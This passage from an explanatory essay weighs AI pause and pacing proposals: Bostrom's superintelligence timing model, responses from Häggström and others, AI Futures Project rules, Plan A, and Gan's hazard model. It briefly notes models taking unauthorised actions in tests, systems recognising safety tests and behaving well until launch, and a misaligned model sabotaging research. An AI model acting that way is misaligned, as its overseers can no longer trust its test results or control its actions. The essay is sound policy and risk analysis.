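Much of the benefit from existing technology has also yet to arrive. During the IIHS study, people drove about 222 billion miles in the places where Waymo operated, more than 4,000 times as far as its driverless cars did. To prevent more crashes there, Waymo mainly needs more cars, permits and passengers. Hospitals still have to learn how to use the models that already exist. In the 2025 tests, MAI-DxO, Microsoft's method of coordinating a diagnosis, raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points. A halt might make existing models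 cheaper to use, if companies served customers with the chips they now use for training.

Safety research could also continue during a halt, and researchers would not soon run out of material if Amodei is right that existing models now give them plenty to study.

This argument holds for benefits people can already measure, but not for the largest benefits forecast. Nobody has shown that existing models can cure most major diseases, however well people use them. Progress on specialised tools would probably slow too, because some are built on general models. For example, MAI-DxO coordinates general models that would stop improving under a halt.

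How much would be lost also depends heavily on what the halt covers. A rule against training models more capable than today's best would still allow most specialised work. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose could restrict much more of it, since medical AI uses some of the same chips and algorithms.

| Benefit | Halt on more capable frontier models | Ban that also covers computing infrastructure and algorithm research |
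|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars and medical tools now in use | Kept | Probably kept, if their computers are exempt |
| Better ways of using existing models | Kept | Uncertain |
| New specialised systems | Mostly kept, with slower progress | Largely lost without exemptions |
| Cures and growth that need more capable AI | Lost for as long as the halt lasts | Lost for as long as the ban lasts |

A narrow halt would therefore keep most of the benefits already supported by good evidence, along with the dangers of the models in use. It would give up the cures, longer lives and faster growth that only more capable AI could bring. Later generations could still have these if the halt ended, but many people alive today could not.

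## When is it better to wait, and for how long?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette. The patient may sensibly accept the operation, or postpone it if surgeons are getting better.

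Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout the paper. He planned a second analysis that would count future generations too, but he says it may never get done.

### Now or never

Suppose the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average remaining life as long as

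(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x can be as high as 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, he told a critic that life expectancy would rise even with a 97 percent risk, but that this doesn't make the risk acceptable. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

The critic had pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model leaves out how benefits are distributed, and that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance. Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on values that life expectancy doesn't measure, so the 97 percent figure can't justify a launch by itself.

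### The timing rule

People could also launch later, when safety research has lowered the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one. Let P be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and k the rate at which safety research reduces P.

Waiting one more year has a cost and two benefits, all measured in expected years of life:

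- A person may die during the year and miss the launch. This costs m₀ × (1 − P)/m₁.
- The launch becomes safer. This gains kP/m₁.
- The person gets to live through the year itself, which gains 1.

Waiting pays as long as the gains exceed the cost. Multiplying everything by m₁ and rearranging gives

P > (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀).

People should therefore wait until P has fallen to the value on the right, and then launch. The formula in the appendix to Bostrom's paper is equivalent.

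With Bostrom's life expectancies, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. This example assumes a starting risk of 50 percent, which is high but close to what some people in the field believe. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, although that is a forecast of what will happen rather than the risk of launching today.

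| Rate of safety progress, k | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4.8 years |

In the middle row, the first year of waiting adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,400 = 70 years of expected life, plus the year itself, and takes away 0.025 × 0.5 × 1,400 = 17.5 years. In the top row, it takes away the same amount but adds only 8 years, so waiting isn't worthwhile.

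The tables in the paper give 9.4 and 3.9 years for the lower two rows. The difference arises because Bostrom uses yearly percentages. A risk that falls by 50 percent a year corresponds to k = 0.69, for which the formula gives 3.9 years. One entry does contain a mistake, which a forum commenter found by rerunning the model. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the correct figure is 31.4.

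In the middle row, about 21 percent of the people alive today would die during the wait, and the launch would still have a 19 percent chance of killing everyone still alive. Even so, each person's chance of reaching the long life would rise from 50 to 64 percent.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

The best wait is longest when safety research makes moderate progress. If progress is very fast, research soon removes most of the risk. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 90 percent a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait and the launch is hardly any safer. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait peaks at about 9.6 years, when k, the rate at which research reduces the risk, is 0.08. When k is below about 0.024, it is best to launch at once.

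So pessimism about safety research can be a reason to hurry, although people who are pessimistic about it usually want to slow down. They usually also think the risk is much higher than 50 percent, which can justify a long wait or never launching. With a starting risk of 99 percent that falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 58 years. If the risk never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

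How long to wait is very sensitive to k when k is small. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent should launch immediately if k is 0.02 but wait 8.7 years if k is 0.05. No existing evidence could distinguish between those two values.

### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Bostrom then changes what a year of life is worth. These are his results for a starting risk of 50 percent, with each row adding an assumption to the one above:

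| Assumption | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Each extra year adds somewhat less value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

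Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because it reduces the value of the longer life people could gain from AI. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years people can already expect are worth 18. If the choice is between building AI now and never building it, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 percent.

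The better life would be after the launch, the more people lose by waiting. A better life can also reverse the effect of discounting, because someone who cares less about later years also dislikes postponing the improvement. If life after the launch is twice as good and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years. But however good that life would be, launching immediately can still be too risky, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With a 3 percent discount rate, the formula gives a wait of about 3.6 years even if life after the launch were infinitely good.

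The last row covers people who would refuse the coin flip. In most cases they wait longer, but not dramatically longer. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, they still launch when the risk of killing everyone is 21 percent.

The best date also differs from person to person. Under the rule without discounting, with a starting risk of 50 percent and k at 0.1, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch within a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. People who are poor or in pain have less to lose and more to gain, so giving priority to the worst off usually means launching earlier.

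One view of fairness instead favors waiting longer. It holds that a life is more or less complete at 70, so old people have little to gain from a launch, while young people have a lot to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people themselves don't seem to hold it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He adds that people would be healthy in the years after a successful launch.

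### Move quickly, then pause

So far safety research has made progress at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once researchers have the actual system they want to make safe. They could test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Progress would slow again after they had solved the easier problems.

In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then by 25 percent over the next year, and after that by 5 percent a year for five years. A starting risk of 50 percent falls to about 35 percent after 0.3 years and 26 percent after 1.3 years, when the best choice is to launch. If the risk later falls by 10 percent a year instead of 5, the best pause is 4.1 years.

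Bostrom also asks whether people should get to that stage sooner. Suppose the system is five years away, and safety research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year in the meantime. The risk is then 39 percent when the system arrives and 20 percent after a pause of 1.3 years. If developers could build the system immediately, they could launch it after the same pause at a risk of 26 percent. In the model, building it immediately is better for people alive today, because they get the benefits five years earlier for six percentage points of added risk. Bostrom's slogan for building the system quickly and then pausing before launch is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

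The rates are assumptions. The plan also assumes developers can keep a dangerous system under control while they study it, because the basic version counts only the danger of the launch. This is a strong assumption, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both had models take unauthorised actions during tests. Bostrom also tries a version where the world's death rate doubles once such systems exist, and the best pauses stay the same length or get shorter. But if studying the system is dangerous, more of the safety research should happen before anyone builds it.

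Others have reached different conclusions about when to pause. In Gan's model, a later pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and findings made earlier would have lost value. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

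The safety researcher Paul Christiano also calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If Christiano is right, AI development has almost reached the stage at which Bostrom recommends pausing, and the two would disagree more about how long a pause should last than about when it should start.

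Bostrom's last addition is safety tests. In this version, the starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, with an average of 50. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. A single pass at the outset would lower the average estimate to about 20 percent, and a single failure would raise it to about 80.

Tests let developers launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, which a fixed launch date does not allow. In one scenario, the tests lengthened the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they shortened the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rose slightly. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. The tests would also fail if a system recognised them and behaved well until its launch.

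### How a pause can go wrong

All these results assume that someone can choose the date. In practice a pause needs laws, treaties or restraint by companies, and Bostrom lists 14 ways it could backfire.

One risk of a pause is overhang, meaning unused potential that builds up during the pause and makes progress sudden afterwards. For example, governments might forbid companies to train stronger models but let them keep buying chips. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, companies would have about 11 times as much computing capacity after two years, and better algorithms too. When the pause ended, they could skip several generations of models, and nobody would have learned from the faults of the models in between. In an extreme case, a pause might last until people could run dangerous models on home computers, where no government could control them.

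wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post, fears nearly the opposite. It argues that AI progress depends heavily on the momentum of investment. If a pause frightened investors away, restarting would be hard, and only the slow improvement of chips would continue.

These two harms can't both happen at full strength. If investment collapsed and computing capacity only doubled in two years, the hardware overhang would be 2-fold instead of 11-fold. Governments could also limit the overhang by restricting chips during the pause or by letting companies scale up only in steps afterwards, but restricting chips would make a collapse in investment more likely.

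Enforcing a pause creates a similar dilemma. If enforcement is weak, AI work may move to less careful developers, secret programmes or uncooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military. Strong enforcement would prevent more of this, but the institutions enforcing the pause could become oppressive.

A pause could also come too early. If people decide it was pointless, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Even a failed call for a pause could discredit those who made it if no catastrophe follows, or lead AI companies to unite in self-defence and push safety researchers aside. But Bostrom accepts that a failed call might bring more money for safety research as a compromise.

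Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent. A forum commenter thought this would follow from Bostrom's rule, since people who decide today to wait three years might decide the same thing next year. That can't happen in the basic model, because by next year the risk will have fallen and the remaining wait will be shorter. But real people may keep putting off a frightening step. And whoever is in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades.

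How likely these harms are depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But such leads last only months. A government can enforce a longer pause, but with more danger of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban could prevent the work from moving to another country, but it is the most likely to become permanent.

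Another forum commenter objected that most of this list describes failed pauses, and that a successful one would stop progress in chips and algorithms too. That is true, but a government can't guarantee that its pause will succeed. Suppose the risk is 20 percent without a pause, 10 percent after a good one and 25 percent after a bad one. Trying to pause is then worthwhile only if the chance of a good pause is more than one in three. We can't tell from the list whether it is, because Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of the harms are.

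### Does the case depend on living for 1,400 years?

Some forum critics thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he meant it as an illustration. Raising the figure makes almost no difference in the timing rule, although one critic claimed that a million years would mean launching immediately in all but extreme cases. With a starting risk of 50 percent and k at 0.1, even an endless life would shorten the wait only from 9.5 to 9.2 years.

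The best wait would be much longer, about 20 years, if superintelligence raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60. If k were also 0.01, the best wait would be 74 years, whereas under the original assumptions that value of k would make it best to launch at once. The case for a short wait therefore depends on drastic life extension, though less than 1,400 years would be enough.

The argument also depends on most people receiving the treatment. If only one person in ten received it, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would still be 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without getting the treatment.

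Another objection is that medicine might extend life without superintelligence, which would reduce the harm from waiting. If remaining life doubled from 40 to 80 years, the best wait in the example would rise from 9.5 to 15.6 years. Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year once a capable system exists but before anyone launches it. In the staged version with a 50 percent risk, the best pause then rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if he also halves the discount rate.

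One commenter complained that Bostrom admits this could change his conclusions a great deal but never estimates how likely it is. Others asked why he ignores cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replied that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer. But longevity research has been slow so far, and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, even though he thinks there is a fair chance that present methods already preserve people well enough. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he considers another reason to pause late. But even an early pause would only slow that work.

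### Whose interests count?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has been influenced by Bostrom's earlier work, finds the new paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper leaves out future generations and counts people's well-being instead of their preferences. He suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a launch should require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

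Häggström is also shocked that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice at a 95 percent risk. In the basic model, this happens only if safety research makes no progress. With a 3 percent discount rate, the best choice in the same case is never to launch.

Bostrom did not reply directly to Häggström on the forum, but he answered similar objections from others. Jan Kulveit commented that people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. As Häggström says, this argument works only for relatives who are already alive. Bostrom agreed that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a different analysis. When Kulveit complained that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes, Bostrom said that working out the consequences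 of a choice doesn't settle who should make it.

Bostrom also said he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible view, and that philosophers can usefully study one part at a time. Häggström anticipated this defence and called it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The criticism is partly fair. The paper's subtitle limits it to existing people, and Bostrom says the paper supports no particular policy. But he also writes, without these qualifications, that surgery is the appropriate comparison for developing superintelligence, and many readers will take that as his advice.

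He also argued that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about all the people who might ever live. A commenter called habryka replied that almost any politician would still consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy. Both are probably right, because most people seem to give future generations some weight, but much less than they give people alive today. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the EA Forum, opposes the idea that risks to humanity's existence carry extraordinary moral weight, an idea it traces to Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste*.

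The timing rule can show how much this dispute matters. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term future, individual deaths during the wait don't count as a cost. What counts is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is h a year, the best time to launch is when P has fallen to h/(k + h). Here are the results for a starting risk of 50 percent, with h set at 0.1 percent for illustration:

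| k | Best for people alive today | Best for humanity's long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Launch at once, at a 50% risk | Wait 170 years, until the risk is 9% |
| 0.1 | Wait 9.5 years, until the risk is 19% | Wait 39 years, until the risk is 1% |
| 0.5 | Wait 4.8 years, until the risk is 5% | Wait 11 years, until the risk is 0.2% |

The middle row shows this conflict. More than 60 percent of today's people would die during a 39-year wait, and their average remaining life would be about 545 years, compared with 700 with an immediate launch at a 50 percent risk. Lifland wants a very small risk and many years of slowdown, which fits the right-hand column much better than the left.

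People who give future generations only some weight fall in between, but not necessarily near the left-hand column. The commenter who found the mistake in Bostrom's table also asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait would rise from 8 months to 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent. People would still expect to live about another 1,000 years.

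Bostrom's advice to hurry towards a capable system therefore depends on the person-affecting view. In the staged example, hurrying saved five years but added six percentage points of risk. With h at 0.1 percent, five more years would add only about half a percentage point of risk from other dangers, so someone concerned with the long-term future should not hurry. The case for pausing before the launch holds on both views, provided that developers can keep the system under control, and the pause should be longer if future generations count.

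## What lies between full speed and a halt?

Most proposals from 2026 are for rules that would slow AI development without ending it. To judge such a rule, we need to know what it limits, who checks that companies comply, and what would make the government tighten or relax it.

### Four rules for American companies

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which contains four tentative rules worked out in about a week. The group would start with the simplest rule and move towards the harder ones.

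The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving no chips for training. Companies could still generate training data and save it for later, and their human researchers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The group sees this pause as a stopgap until the government is ready for rules that allow training.

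The second rule sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. A company could cheat by labeling capability research as safety research, so the group would make it publish the code and results of all work done on the safety chips. A company that cheated would then be paying for research that all its competitors could use. But publication could make the safety research less useful, because companies won't run their best secret algorithms in experiments they have to publish. The group would therefore start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, let auditors approve exceptions, and raise the minimum once the system worked.

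The government would also measure the companies' models regularly and adjust the shares if capabilities grew too fast. It would probably have to adjust them, because a fixed share of a growing total also grows. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 10 percent of it next year will equal 40 percent of today's total.

Under the third rule, companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public might get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it. The rule has little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then almost as good as a new one, but it has a large effect if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. People who doubt that this will happen therefore have less reason to object. The rule also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape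 its successor to share its goals.

The fourth rule limits the danger itself. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, say, 1 percent a month. Companies would have a reason to do anything that lowers the risk, such as using a safer but less efficient algorithm or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. But the estimates would be subjective, companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

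A cap of 1 percent a month also allows a lot of danger. If three companies each stayed exactly at the cap, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent after 17 months and about 60 percent after 30. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. A monthly cap does not limit how many months the danger lasts.

For the middle two rules, auditors inside the companies would check how staff use the chips and the models. The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can replace all of a company's human software engineers. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. In August they disagreed about whether to start strict pacing immediately, but all wanted trials, especially of a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

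They have also become warier of the fourth rule. In August they considered a well-run risk cap ideal, but thought it needed more preparation. In December Lifland cited a newer post by the group, which argued that a risk cap is not the right way to pace AI development at present. Lifland preferred to cap the computing power companies use for AI research.

### Superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project estimates that rules for American companies alone could gain about a year before China caught up. Its more ambitious plan, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group stresses that the plan is a recommendation, not its best guess about what will happen.

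The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the plan would work. The two governments trace existing chips and control the supply of new ones. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can monitor the other. Companies keep training models there, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising it, at roughly the level of the best human experts, and AI systems of that level work on alignment under heavy guard. Companies also have to publish their AI research. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should reveal everything except the models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

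The group behind the plan expects the deal to weaken with time, so the plan doesn't last longer. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. The group also estimates that inspectors would find only about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country could use the rest to build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so people may eventually be able to train such an AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

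Some critics think the publication rule makes this last problem worse. One commenter in the forum discussion of *AI 2040* feared that open research would lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to make controls on data centres useless, and wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances. One of the plan's authors replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter wanted to keep chips scarce instead, and thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Both critics give more weight than *AI 2040* does to the length of the delay, and less to what outsiders could learn from published research.

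*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection, that the plan has no proper procedure for deciding what to forbid. In the scenario, countries ban a training method if most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. This is a real gap, because governments will disagree most about methods that are both profitable and possibly dangerous, which are the ones that most need a procedure.

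*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter plan. The agreement would limit the computation used in a training run and restrict dangerous research until development could proceed safely, while letting people keep the AI applications they already have.

Other critics find even Plan A oppressive. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Alexander's blog, replies that the direct effect of the chip rules would probably be a price rise of a few percent. Since the price of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, a 5 percent increase would set buyers back about seven weeks. The essay accepts that enforcing a rule can do more harm than the rule itself, as when drug bans led to police raids without warning. But most AI chips sit in huge data centres that are hard to hide, so the police would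 have much less reason to search people's homes.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay begins from two recent changes. There was an incident with OpenAI's agents, and AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. Amodei says extra time is more useful now than in 2023 because trying to solve alignment with that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

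The comparison is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker one about other uses of time. Governments could have spent 2023 training auditors and writing laws, neither of which requires a model that can deceive people. Amodei himself wants extra time partly for public debate, and people could have used extra time in 2023 for that too.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

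1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise make this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is the basis for the others, since nobody can enforce a limit without knowing what a company is doing. Embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Banks already work with government supervisors in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step in September and has since begun working with evaluators. A White House accord recommends similar arrangements for the whole industry.

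In November Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. The details below come mostly from the passages that Lifland quotes.

| Principle | What the law would require or allow |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models |
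| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives them roughly the access of an employee |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | The government can block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

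Amodei would let states pass stronger laws in most areas and would hold companies liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Lifland also supports most of the list but doubts that anyone can yet assess risk well enough to avoid disputes over which models to block. He still thinks the government should have that power, because otherwise companies would judge the dangers of their own products.

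### How much delay would the waits buy?

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, reportedly from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

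Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay AI progress. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer than the wait because researchers would build each generation with weaker tools than they would otherwise have. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout, the two delays would be about two weeks and four weeks.

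The six-week training delay looks more impressive but would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can give up much of its commercial lead without delaying dangerous AI by much.

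Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is almost speechless at the 14-day wait. In September he had compared the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and that the driver should stop. Even on a generous reading, if six more generations of Claude led to dangerous AI, waiting 14 days after each would add only 12 weeks at most, plus any time lost to working with weaker tools.

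The legal wait would be several times longer, but much shorter than the nine months in the AI Futures Project's rule. Lifland supports the shorter waits partly as practice. They would be enough if a few months of extra safety research could make a large difference, but he expects solving the problem to take many years.

### Testing the rules in a model

Gan has done the fullest analysis of rules like these. In that analysis, the company at full speed again takes 18 months to get from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at practically all mental work, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. It uses half its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

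Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that also protects later models. The hazard rate is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of the current model, v is the speed at which capability grows, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the whole hazard.

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the hazard from three companies together at about 0.049 a month and to let no advance in capability come more than 12 months late. The limit on delay is meant to keep a rival from overtaking.

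The best answer Gan found takes advantage of the growth in computing power. For the first year the company puts every chip into safety research, and its models don't advance. By the end of that year it has four times as many chips as at the start, so half of the original number is one-eighth of the new total. The company can then run its original capability programme on one-eighth of its chips and use the rest for safety research. Computing power keeps growing at the same rate, so these shares stay the same every month, and each advance arrives exactly a year late.

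This works only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if safety research gets all the chips, or about 17 months altogether. The company has 30 months, so no rule could keep both promises if productivity were below 57 percent of the assumed value. The plan above needs at least 69 percent, and Gan doesn't know whether another plan would work between 57 and 69 percent.

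| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety research, then all spare chips to safety | 69% of the assumed value | 8% at that productivity, 2% at the assumed value | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then spare chips shared with customers | 100% | 8% at the assumed value | 4.1% |
| A year of safety research, then nearly all spare chips to customers | 108% | 9% at the assumed value, with the ceiling broken | 4.7% |

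The figure in the first row is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If anything, this comparison understates the benefit, because the 75 percent assumes the higher productivity, and full speed would be more dangerous at the lower productivity.

The 13 percent loss is harder to accept. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and the loss looks small only because, in the model, AI services become so much more valuable that the first two years account for 7 percent of the five-year total. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps growing on schedule, although a company with no customers would struggle to pay for more chips. The second plan, with 7.5 months of lost service, is easier to imagine but requires more confidence in safety research.

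### Early months and late months

In the model, an early month of pause is usually worth more than a late one. A month of safety research reduces all the danger still ahead, but the company remains exposed to the danger of its current model while it waits. At the start, the cumulative hazard ahead is 1.386 and the current hazard is 0.002 a month. Pausing then for a month of ordinary safety research lowers later hazards by 8.3 percent and removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. The benefit shrinks as the company advances, and after about 16 months a pause of this kind does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and less danger lies ahead for research to reduce.

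If the company stops capability research for the first 12 months and moves the chips it used to safety research, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. Starting later gains little, even under assumptions that favour it. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what is learned early becomes useless, the best time to start is month 9, which cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting at once.

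The AI Futures Project prefers to save time for later, because smarter AI systems could help with alignment. The disagreement depends on how many of the findings from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. Amodei calls today's models a gold mine for research, but that leaves open how long the findings will stay useful.

### Rules that could make things worse

Gan also considers what would happen if safety research achieved nothing. In that case, a limit on capability research that stretched the 18 months to 30 would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. A lag on the models used for research would raise it by about 17 points, because most of the delay would come late, when the models are most dangerous.

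A one-year pause at the start would still lower the risk by almost 5 points, because the company would resume with more chips and get through the dangerous levels faster. Bostrom and others fear this overhang, but it helps here because Gan assumes that moving faster doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it does, the benefit could disappear.

Gan then compared the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works, setting each to use a year of delay:

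| Rule | What a regulator has to observe | Change in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | How companies classify their computing power | 15 to 71 lower |
| A year's pause, with research chips moved to safety | That capability research has stopped and the chips do safety research | 21 to 68 lower |
| A lag on the models used for research | Which models researchers use | Between 36 lower and 12 higher |
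| A monthly risk cap | The danger itself | Between 74 lower and 24 higher |

The risk cap has both the best and the worst results because it slows the company mainly near the end, which helps if safety research is most productive then and can hurt if it isn't. A cap also makes the length of the delay unpredictable. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, keeping to the same ceiling would add 25 months instead of 12, which a country in a race might not tolerate. With minimum shares, the delay is known in advance but the remaining danger isn't.

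The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the year's lead are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, and Gan's figure for safety productivity rests on the group's guess that regulation could lower the risk to 40 percent. The model therefore can't confirm that pacing works. In the model, the first plan works if a month of normal safety research removes at least 5.8 percent of all later danger, and no plan can keep both promises if the figure is below 4.8 percent. Nobody has measured this figure, and no experiment so far is nearly precise enough to distinguish 4.8 percent from 5.8 percent.

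### Preparing society instead

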